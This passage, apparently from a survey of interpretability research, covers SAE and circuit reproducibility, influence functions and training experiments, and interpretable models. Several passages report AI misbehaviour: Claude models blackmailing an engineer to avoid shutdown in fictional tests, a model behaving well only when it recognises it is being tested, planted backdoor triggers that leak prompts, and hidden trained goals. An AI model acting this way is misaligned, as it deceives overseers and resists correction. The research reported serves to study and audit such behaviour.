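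The amount of training data has a large effect on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 5 to 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million.

| Training tokens | Features shared, ReLU SAE | Features shared, BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
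| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

SAEs trained on the smaller sets had almost as low a reconstruction error as those trained on the full set, so a low error doesn't show that an SAE's features are reproducible. Weak matches can also pair unrelated features. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one feature responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

### Circuits across samples and settings

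To find a circuit, researchers typically average the estimated effect of each edge over many prompts and keep the edges with the largest effects. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the effects vary between prompts. When they patched each edge of GPT-2 small individually, the standard deviation of its effect was often close to half the average. When they used edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects faster from gradients, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

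They then repeated the search on 100 bootstrap samples, using EAP-IG on three tasks and three models with up to about a billion parameters. To compare two circuits, they used the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. They also ran the search on new datasets and on paraphrased prompts:

| What changed | Average overlap between circuits | Prompts where circuit and model gave different answers |
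|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample of the prompts | 0.56 | 44% |
| New dataset of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Surprisingly, resampling the old prompts changed the circuits more than using new ones did. Bootstrap samples contain fewer distinct prompts, which adds noise, but that may not fully explain the difference. The paraphrasing test also left out one of the three tasks, so the averages are not strictly comparable.

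The analysis settings also mattered. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings on an instruction-tuned Llama model with a billion parameters. When the task was to complete a date range with a later year, one combination found a circuit whose overlap with the most typical circuit was only 0.09, although each disagreed with the model on about 20% of the prompts. Circuits for the indirect-object task overlapped just as little, but they had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of the prompts, so their differences reveal little about the model's mechanism.

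A better estimate can remove some of the variation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that EAP-IG gives equal weight to the gradients at each step between two inputs, even if the activation changes much more in some steps than in others. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in the activation during that step:

score = Σ (gradient at step k) × (activation at step k+1 − activation at step k)

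Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and then stays at 1, and the gradient is 2 in the first step and 0 in the second. Multiplying the gradient by the change in each step and adding the results gives the activation's contribution, 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2. EAP-IG instead multiplies the average gradient, 1, by the total change, 1, which gives 1. Across four models and three tasks, the circuits found by CEAP overlapped between samples at least as much as those found by EAP-IG, and often more.

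Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt in a subject-verb agreement task. The GPT-2 small circuits fell into two groups of sentence templates that shared almost no edges. This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.80 for paraphrased prompts, but averaging over a mixed set of prompts may hide differences between templates.

Circuits with different edges can still do the same thing, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* showed for words of different frequencies. But Wu and colleagues also give an example of a circuit that did not transfer. Patching it made the model favour plural verbs on one prompt and singular verbs on another.

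### Scores that depend on the test

The same circuit can get very different scores depending on how researchers test it. Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that the indirect-object circuit's faithfulness dropped under other kinds of ablation. Scores can also depend on whether researchers keep all the outgoing connections of a circuit's parts. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, keeping them raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

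Miller and colleagues also noticed that a circuit with a good average score can do very badly on individual prompts. Wu and colleagues attribute most of this to dividing by a small number, which also distorts patching results when two prompts have similar scores. If the model's effect on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the ratio of the circuit's effect to the model's is 21 instead of the ideal 1, even though the two differ by only 0.2. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the worst scores usually came from prompts on which the model had hardly any effect. Reporting the difference alongside the ratio would make such cases easy to recognise.

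### What stays the same

Some findings are much more consistent across models. A 2024 study led by Curt Tigges followed circuits for the indirect-object task and for sequences such as numbers or months through the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the algorithms remained stable while the components that carried them out changed. Van der Wal and colleagues note that several well-known kinds of attention head also appeared at about the same point in training, after 2 to 10 billion tokens, regardless of the model's size. However, the 2024 study compared whole attention heads, so it could have missed differences in the connections between them.

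There is similar evidence for SAE features. Ghosh and colleagues cite Lan and colleagues, who found that these features span similar spaces even in different language models. This fits with the finding that subspaces in GPT-2 were stable across seeds even though individual features changed.

Broader descriptions tend to be more stable than detailed ones. An edge in a circuit may disappear when researchers resample the prompts, even if the algorithm it belongs to survives retraining. Modular addition may be another example. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks using the "clock" and "pizza" algorithms both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers. In both kinds of network, groups of neurons respond to numbers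 at roughly regular intervals. Each group narrows the answer to several candidates, and the groups together single out one.

But a description can also be stable because it is vague. "The network adds two numbers" is true of every successful network in these experiments but doesn't explain how any of them works. The account that covers both the clock and pizza methods is much more informative, but it leaves out a difference between them. A network that uses the pizza method gives weaker scores to pairs of numbers on opposite sides of a circle, and only an account that separates the two methods predicts this. To predict such errors, researchers have to find out which method their network uses.

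### What a report should contain

The studies above suggest four things that readers need in order to judge how far a result depends on the analysis:

- *Repeated analyses.* Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 bootstrap samples for circuits, and tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. For a claim about a single SAE feature, researchers should check whether it reappears with other seeds. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests keeping only the edges that most runs select.
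- *Intervals.* A faithfulness of 0.87 means more if readers know whether it ranged from 0.85 to 0.89 or from 0.50 to 1.10 across samples.
- *Held-out prompts.* Researchers should test an explanation on prompts that they didn't use to find it, including new sentence templates and different kinds of text. testingthewaters adds a useful standard, which is whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does.
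- *Stated settings.* These include the ablation method, the threshold, the size of the dictionary and the number of training tokens. Researchers should also report what happens when they change the most important ones. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, moving to the next threshold up or down changed the size of circuits two- to threefold, but changed how well they transferred by at most 5.5 percentage points.

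Repeating an analysis can't detect an error that occurs every time. If every sample of prompts comes from the same narrow dataset, a neuron may get the same wrong label in all of them.

How much researchers need to repeat also depends on the claim. Explaining one released model doesn't require retraining it, but a claim about how transformers in general learn to add or to copy names requires several independently trained models. Training several large models is expensive, but for small ones researchers can use the roughly 7,000 checkpoints that van der Wal and colleagues released.

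## Experiments on training: why the model learned this

Patching and ablation can show which neurons make Llama 3.1 8B choose a plural verb, but not why training produced those neurons. Both methods test claims about a finished model by changing its activations while its weights stay fixed. A claim that something in training produced a behaviour is about how the model got those weights. The direct way to test it is to train the model again with one thing changed, such as a document, a category of text or the learning rate, and see whether the behaviour still appears.

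To prevent a fault from recurring, developers need to know what in training caused it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour among the current priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team. Looking inside a model can suggest where to search, and it led researchers to the mismatched training examples that may have made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answer in Russian. Training without those examples would show whether they were the cause.

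### Leaving out one patient

For a least-squares regression, nobody has to train again. Suppose a clinic predicts blood pressure from salt alone and has five patients:

| Salt (grams a day) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 120 | 122 | 124 | 126 | 148 |

The best line is 102.4 + 3.2 × salt. It predicts 147.2 for the last patient, so the residual e is only 0.8. This looks like a good prediction, but the patient's own reading pulled the line up. Leverage measures how strongly each reading affects its own prediction. With one input, it is

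hᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)² / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average input, here 8. The last patient's leverage is 1/5 + 36/50 = 0.92. If the clinic had left this patient out, the prediction error would have been

e / (1 − h) = 0.8 / 0.08 = 10

We can check this by hand. The other four patients lie exactly on the line 110 + 2 × salt, which predicts 138 for someone who eats 14 grams, 10 below the true value. Leaving out this one patient also lowers the slope from 3.2 to 2, so the model learned 3.2 because of that patient.

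With several inputs, hᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, and a single fit gives the leave-one-out error for every patient. The formula is exact because least squares has one solution, which, unlike a transformer's weights, doesn't depend on a random seed or the order of the data.

### The cost of training again

A developer usually completes only one full training run of a frontier model, because a second would cost about as much as the first. Even with small models, testing single examples is slow. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch. For each of eight seeds, they trained four copies that were identical until step 200 of 9,536. At that step, they replaced one of the batch's 256 rows in three of the copies with a true passage, an invented one or random characters.

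Each run took 9.8 hours, for a total of 13 days across all 32. The training data had about 2.4 million rows, so leaving out each row in turn would take about 2,700 years at that speed. K2-Horizon's 32B model has 34.8 billion parameters, about 280 times as many as the model trained in these runs, so a run on the same text would need roughly 280 times as much computation.

Fifty steps after the change, models that had seen a passage gave its tokens about 4% more probability than models that had seen the other passage. This held for both passages and all eight seeds. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference. For the invented passage, their test would probably have detected an effect of the original size, so the effect had most likely shrunk. For the true passage, the final measurements were so noisy that the effect could have remained at full size without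 being detected.

Changing the row also moved the final weights 44% as far as changing the seed did. The distance was nearly the same whether the row contained prose or random characters, so it is a poor measure of what a text taught the model.

Random variation between runs makes these experiments even more expensive, because a difference between one run with a document and one without it may be due to chance. Let σ be the standard deviation between runs and δ the average effect of the change. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level, researchers need about

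n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

runs in each group. If accuracy varies by 2 points between runs, a 2-point effect takes about 16 runs with the document and 16 without. A 1-point effect takes 63 of each.

Giving both runs in each pair the same seed can reduce the number of pairs needed from n to about (1 − ρ) × n, where ρ is the correlation between the paired results. But in Speck and Shepard's main comparison of finished models, the correlation was close to zero, so pairing barely reduced the number needed.

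### Estimating the effect of an example

Influence functions estimate the result of retraining without doing it. If z is one of n training examples and z′ is a test example, removing z changes the loss on z′ by approximately

(1/n) × ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, or how that loss changes with each weight. If ∇L(z) and ∇L(z′) point the same way, training on z also lowers the loss on z′. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it accounts for how much changing the weights would raise the loss on the rest of the data.

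The formula calculates the effect of giving an example slightly less weight, then scales it up proportionally to estimate the effect of removing the example. In the salt regression, it predicts that removing the last patient will lower the slope by 0.1, but the slope falls by 1.2. The estimate is too small by a factor of 1/(1 − h) = 12.5, where h is the patient's leverage. For a patient with a leverage of 0.01, it would be off by only 1%, so the method works well for typical examples but is least accurate for the most influential ones.

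For K2-Horizon's 32B model, the Hessian would have about 10²¹ entries, so researchers must approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of large networks. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) found that influence functions often predict poorly how a neural network would change if it were retrained from scratch without one example. They are much better at predicting what happens if we start from the finished model and change its loss on one example, while penalising changes to its weights and its other predictions. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) also interprets influence estimates as describing this kind of small adjustment to a finished model.

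In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) avoid most of these approximations by following the training run backwards. They fix the seed and data order, then use the chain rule to calculate how a small change in each example's weight would have affected every later update. To test the scores, they removed random 1% samples of the training data, retrained, and compared the predicted losses with the real ones. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma 2B fine-tuned on instructions. Earlier methods reached 0.25 for the classifier and did no better than chance for Gemma.

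One such calculation scores every training example, but only for a single prediction, and it takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) proposes ways to reduce the compute needed to explain many predictions. MAGIC's estimates also get worse as more data is removed at once (Ilyas and Engstrom tested removing up to 20%), because it still assumes proportional effects.

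The Gemma result is for fine-tuning, and the method has not worked as well for a full training run from scratch. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on web text and arithmetic. In an 86-million-parameter model, the quantity that MAGIC passes backwards grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over 30,518 steps, and 45% of the scores overflowed. Capping the growth gave finite scores, but their correlation with the results of actual retraining was only 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs, not distinguishable from chance. The correlation was 0.86–0.99 over stretches of 100 steps in a 152-million-parameter model.

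These accurate scores still apply to only one run. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the new ranking of the same blocks of text had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old one. A test within one run doesn't show how much the scores depend on the seed, so *Small edits, large models* (2026) repeats a MAGIC analysis of fine-tuning with ten seeds.

Whole categories of data gave more consistent results. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were two to three times as common among the most influential blocks as in the data overall, and this pattern held across runs. However, they were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, so the scores didn't show whether a category helped on balance. Lee and colleagues therefore removed each category and trained on from a checkpoint, with three seeds:

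| Data removed | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Arithmetic facts | 126 |
| Code | 139 |
| Verbal instructions | 144 |

The worked examples were necessary here, but they had the same format as the test, so the models may have needed them to learn the format as well as the arithmetic.

### Checking a method against a known answer

Researchers can also train a known trait into a model and test whether a method finds it. In the sleeper agents, for example, a probe detected the trigger almost perfectly. But deliberately installing a trait may leave a much clearer mark than ordinary training does, so a method that finds an installed trait may still miss one that nobody planted.

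In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions on properties that models learn from ordinary text. They removed all the sentences they could find with a certain property, trained a second model without them, and identified the test examples that only the original model got right. They then checked whether influence functions picked out the removed sentences as the cause. One property was the use of words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, as in "I'm not playing anymore". Removing sentences with these words lowered accuracy from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

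The results varied greatly between properties. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences had the property. The best figure was 51% for words like "anymore" and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". A keyword search found sentences with reflexives every time. For facts, such as which country Warsaw is the capital of, influence functions reached at most 35%.

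Some of these apparent failures may be correct. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Facts are even harder to trace to particular sentences. Removing the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, along with many that mentioned only one, lowered accuracy on well-covered facts by less than 4 percentage points. The model must have learned many of its answers from other evidence, or guessed them from which names are common. Sindlinger and colleagues used only one seed and models no larger than GPT-2 medium, so their percentages may not hold for larger models.

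### Several experiments in one run

If a full training run is too expensive for one question, researchers can use it to study several. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens and built ten experiments into the run, which together changed 1.8% of the data. They compared it with an existing model that had nearly the same training but none of the experiments.

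In one experiment, researchers inserted answers to benchmark questions into the training data. The model's accuracy rose by about one percentage point on questions whose answers appeared four times, and by 19 points on those whose answers appeared 144 times. In another, they planted a trigger phrase that made the model reveal its prompt. Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies that had used separate training runs, and all five reached the same broad conclusions.

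In one experiment that repeated an earlier finding about memorisation, the model completed 74% of a set of passages word for word, although it had never seen those exact passages in training. Removing only exact copies of a text from the training data might therefore not stop a model from reproducing it.

Combining experiments assumes that they are independent, meaning that the distribution of each one's results doesn't depend on which others are present. Adding arithmetic problems, for example, must not change how well the model remembers invented facts. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested this by training a partly trained model a little further on the data from one experiment and measuring the outcomes of all the experiments, then repeating this for each experiment. They found no significant effects of one experiment on another, although the method wasn't suitable for the memorisation experiment.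 They did find links between benchmarks using the same method. Training on the answers to an easy science test raised accuracy on a harder one by 6.2 points.

Such a short test could miss interactions that build up over a full run. All ten experiments also share one seed. This matters less when researchers can compare many items inside one model, such as questions whose answers appeared different numbers of times. But they can't use a single run to study the effect of the learning rate or the model's size, because those are the same for every item in it.

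### Small models as stand-ins

Researchers can train small models many times because each run takes little compute, but the results may depend on model size. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated their ten experiments with models of 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The planted trigger worked even in the smallest. Leaked benchmark answers had a larger effect in larger models, so testing only a small model would have led researchers to underestimate the problem. The arithmetic training improved reasoning only in models with at least 546 million parameters, so researchers who tested only the smallest might have concluded that the data was useless.

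A method can also look better on a small model than it is. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments, influence functions were much better at finding sentences with reflexives when the model had trained on less text. Even a model with 2.7 billion parameters is about a thousandth the size of Kimi K3, so agreement among these models is limited evidence about the largest ones.

### Comparing fine-tuning data

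Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a much smaller dataset. It is the most practical way to run training experiments on a production model because researchers can start several versions from the same weights and change only the new data. However, they can't vary what the model learned before fine-tuning.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used fine-tuning to study why Claude models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the tests. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. A larger dataset of this kind, with 85 million tokens, lowered it to about 1%.

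They got the same result from only 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave advice. In the last step of creating this data, Claude rewrote the responses to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%. Since most of the process stayed the same, this is good evidence that the quality of the responses mattered.

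The original cause of Claude's misbehaviour is harder to establish. Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame gaps in safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chats and had not prepared the models to act on their own with software tools. In unfamiliar situations, they suggest, the models fell back on patterns from pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Training on stories about well-behaved AI reduced the misbehaviour, but it could have done so even if science fiction had not caused the problem. Alignment also improved during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, even in the model without the new data. This is better evidence about the cause because it makes it less likely that reinforcement learning had taught the misbehaviour, although the researchers used only environments meant to make models harmless. Pretraining a model without stories about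 dangerous AI would test the science fiction explanation directly.

The improvements from training on documents about Anthropic's principles persisted through reinforcement learning in a smaller Claude model. Anthropic has since used these methods in every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, and Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the misbehaviour tests. This is encouraging, but Anthropic also changed other parts of the training, so it is not a controlled comparison. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale.

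A low score can also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios much like the tests, and it almost never resorted to blackmail when tested. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5.

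## Simpler models, or partial understanding of large ones

If developers could read a model, they would not have to trace a fault through a network's layers or training data. Cynthia Rudin starts from this point in a 2019 journal article, arguing that explanations of black boxes are unfaithful and that readable models are often just as accurate. She concludes that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions such as bail or medical treatment.

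### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

According to Rudin, a completely faithful explanation would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation matches a bank's model on 90% of 10,000 loan applications, it is wrong about the other 1,000, and an applicant can't tell which group they are in.

Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica fitted a regression to COMPAS scores and found that race still had weight after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that this weight doesn't show that COMPAS itself uses race. If the COMPAS score follows a curve with age and the regression gets the shape of that curve wrong, the regression can partly compensate by giving weight to race, which is correlated with age in the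 data. ProPublica also compared error rates between Black and white defendants, and that evidence doesn't depend on the regression.

The objection is stronger against explanations that stand in for a whole model than against narrow claims that can be tested by intervening on the model. When researchers replaced the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", and that result holds even though the attribution graph left out most of the network. Interventions can still mislead, though, and Méloux and colleagues include causal analyses among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

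To show that simple models can match complex ones, Rudin compares COMPAS with a rule list that predicts arrest within two years if the defendant

- is male and aged 18 to 20, or
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or
- has more than three prior offences.

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, whose questionnaire has more than 130 items. This fits her view that a simple model can be as accurate as a complex one when the outcome is noisy, as reoffending is.

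Rudin recommends that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. As a milder alternative, she suggests requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same problem. Neither rule specifies what to do when the interpretable model is clearly worse.

Using a readable model also doesn't guarantee that people will notice its mistakes, as the apartment experiments showed.

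### Tables and texts

Rudin's claim about accuracy holds up fairly well for tabular data, where each column has a meaning. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of generalized additive model with seven common machine learning methods on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. On the pneumonia data, a readable model was slightly better than a random forest.

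Readable models have since gained a stronger competitor in TabPFN, a transformer trained on millions of artificial tables, which Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) present in *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model*. It takes a whole training table as input and predicts the missing labels directly, without producing a set of coefficients for the problem. On datasets with up to 10,000 rows, it outperformed earlier methods by a wide margin. In classification, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest alternatives did after four hours of tuning. A readable model may therefore be less accurate again, though an average over many datasets doesn't show how much accuracy a hospital would lose on its own data.

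The accuracy gap between simple and large models is wider for text, which has no ready-made columns. In *Baselines and Bigrams*, Wang and Manning (2012) classified long film reviews as favourable or unfavourable with 91.2% accuracy, using a linear model that has one weight for each word and each pair of neighbouring words. XLNet, a transformer from 2019, reached over 96%, making fewer than half as many mistakes. Each of the linear model's weights belongs to a known word or word pair, but there are far too many for a person to read them all.

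Simple methods do even worse at writing text. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that searches trillions of tokens for the longest passage that matches the end of the current text, then predicts whichever token most often came next. Anyone can check a prediction by looking up the passages behind it. The model gets 47% of next tokens right, which is impressive for a method that only counts, but it can't work out the answer to a question that nobody has written down.

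No readable model performs as well as a transformer on open-ended language tasks, so Rudin's condition isn't met for them. People who need a transformer's abilities can try to read a simpler model that approximates it, or train a transformer whose parts are easier to read.

### Simple stand-ins for a transformer

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complex one. Suppose a network's blood pressure prediction rises by 1 for each gram of salt up to 15 grams and by 3 for each gram after that. If a clinic's patients all eat between 5 and 15 grams, a surrogate with a salt coefficient of 1.0 can match the network perfectly. For a new patient who eats 20 grams, the surrogate's prediction is 10 lower than the network's. Testing the surrogate on more patients who eat between 5 and 15 grams would not have revealed this error.

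Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, approximated transformers' predictions with rules based on counts in the training data. A rule might predict the token that most often followed the last three tokens, or ignore one of the three. For each context, Nguyen chose the rule that best fit the transformer's prediction. That rule gave the same top prediction as the transformer 79% of the time on simple children's stories and 68% of the time on Wikipedia. The rules describe many of the transformer's predictions but don't explain how it selects a rule, so they can't predict its output on their own.

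In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether surrogates still match the original model when the data changes. They trained small transformers on sequences of balanced brackets and on code, then simplified the models' internal vectors. One method kept only the few directions in which the vectors varied most. Another grouped the vectors into clusters and replaced each with its cluster's centre.

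The simplified models matched the originals closely on text like the training data, but less closely on tests such as deeper nesting of brackets. With clustering, this can happen if the clusters correspond to the nesting depths seen in training. A bracket at a new depth then has no matching cluster and is put in the wrong one, even though the original vector may still have contained the right depth. In some other cases the simplified model generalised better than the original. This also makes it a bad explanation, because a reader would expect the original to succeed on inputs where the original fails.

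These were small models and artificial tasks, so the size of the gap may differ in a large language model. But a close match on ordinary text is still weak evidence that a surrogate will match the original on unusual prompts, so researchers who want to use it for such prompts have to compare the two models on them.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck forces a network to pass through a layer of named quantities on the way to its answer. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained one network to read knee X-rays. It first predicts concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and a second, smaller model uses only those concepts to grade the severity of arthritis:

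x → concepts c → grade

With invented weights, the second step could be

grade = 0.5 × spurs + 1.0 × narrowing

If a doctor sees that the joint space is normal, they can change "narrowing" from 1 to 0, which lowers the grade by 1.0. An ordinary network has no comparable value to correct. Koh and colleagues found that the bottleneck version was about as accurate as a standard network on X-rays and slightly less accurate at identifying bird species.

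However, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that a concept's value can contain information its name doesn't suggest. Suppose "narrowing" is 0.9 for patients over 60 and 0.8 for younger patients with the same X-ray findings. A doctor would read both values as "yes", but the second model can use the difference to estimate age. Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 prevents this leak, but the model then can't use any information missing from the list of concepts, so it may become less accurate.

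A complete list of concepts is hard to imagine for open-ended text. For text generation, *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) adds a layer of unlabelled units beside the labelled ones and trains the unlabelled units not to carry the named concepts. This keeps the model fluent, but anything missing from the list passes through the unlabelled units.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

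Researchers can also make a network easier to interpret without naming its concepts in advance. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few inputs and outputs, which removed many of the tiny, irrelevant connections found in an ordinary network.

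To find the circuit for a task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that still did it well, with every other part fixed at its average value. One task was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit uses five entries of the residual stream, two MLP neurons, and one query-key channel and one value channel of an attention head:

1. One neuron responds to any quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
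2. The attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

A person can follow every step of a circuit in a sparse model. Across the tasks tested, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

Another circuit determines how many brackets to close at the end of a nested list. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over the text so far. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, so the researchers predicted that long lists would cause errors. They wrote lists to exploit this weakness, and the model made the predicted mistake. Few circuits in ordinary language models have yielded such a specific prediction about a failure.

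The main obstacle is the computation required. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models with similar abilities. They also had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, whereas K2-Horizon's 32B model has 34.8 billion. The trade-off between ability and readability did improve in larger sparse models.

Gao and colleagues also tried linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, using maps at each layer that translate activations in both directions. Changing a readable part of the sparse model could then change the ordinary model in a predictable way. They describe these results as preliminary. If the link worked well at scale, developers could keep their best models. But the sparse model would again be a surrogate, and developers would have to test it on unfamiliar text.

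### The case for understanding everything

Someone who can read all four terms of the blood pressure formula knows that smoking doesn't affect the prediction, but someone who has read only three can't be sure. The best argument for reverse-engineering a whole network is that, although partial understanding can reveal a fault, ruling one out may require an account of everything the network does.

In a 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped that researchers would understand the inner workings of AI systems before models became overwhelmingly powerful. The case looked weaker then than it does now, because most researchers believed they had to untangle superposition before they could begin.

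Cammarata thinks this belief sent the field in the wrong direction. If neurons already have readable roles, researchers can do what he calls rapid normal science: look at neurons and circuits, study how they relate, watch data flow through them and test explanations with experiments. They don't have to train a second network first and argue about whether it has found the right features. He says the retrained InceptionV1 is the first non-trivial neural network he feels he mostly understands, and that he has seen similarly readable neurons in language models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

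InceptionV1 is tiny by current standards. Understanding it shows that a complete account is a reasonable goal for some networks, but it is much weaker evidence that the same goal is reasonable for language models. Cammarata has described neurons in language models, but nobody has assembled a full account of these models' computations.

### Judging partial understanding by what it can do

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind no longer makes full reverse engineering its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, announced that the team would instead work on problems that matter for the safe development of highly capable AI and measure its progress on concrete tasks. Introducing an interview with Nanda, the podcast host Robert Wiblin summarised Nanda's position more bluntly, saying that the most ambitious vision is probably dead.

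The team's leading example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Sonnet 4.5 was much better than earlier models at recognising when it was being tested, and it behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers made a steering vector for awareness of being tested from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Subtracting this vector from the model's activations raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8%.

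The researchers understood very little of the model when they did this. Sparse autoencoders, despite years of work on them, did no better than the vector. Google DeepMind concludes that deep understanding isn't necessary for useful results. The 8% figure is uncertain, though. The vector only partly removed the awareness, so the true rate might be higher, and steering can also change behaviour through unrelated side effects.

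The team also draws on its own experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations, without knowing what level of error would be good enough. It learned more from tasks with clear outcomes. For example, the team had expected a classifier built on a few SAE features to hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. SAEs were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal.

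Such tasks can test understanding as well as usefulness. In one study, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. Claims about mechanisms can also be tested by their predictions. For example, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply.

A task may also not represent the real problem well. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such statements but miss a model that deceives more carefully.

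Some researchers think this approach gives up too early. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that requiring a result within ten years steers people away from important discoveries. Another replies that most progress comes from gradual improvements. The team allows curiosity-driven projects but recommends a time limit, usually two weeks, after which researchers should look for a task that tests their findings. Many of the results about circuits and neurons that the team now builds on needed more than two weeks.

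### The case against starting from the parts

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that large models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists start with larger patterns to predict the weather instead of following every molecule, and psychologists do the same to explain a decision instead of adding up the contribution of every neuron.

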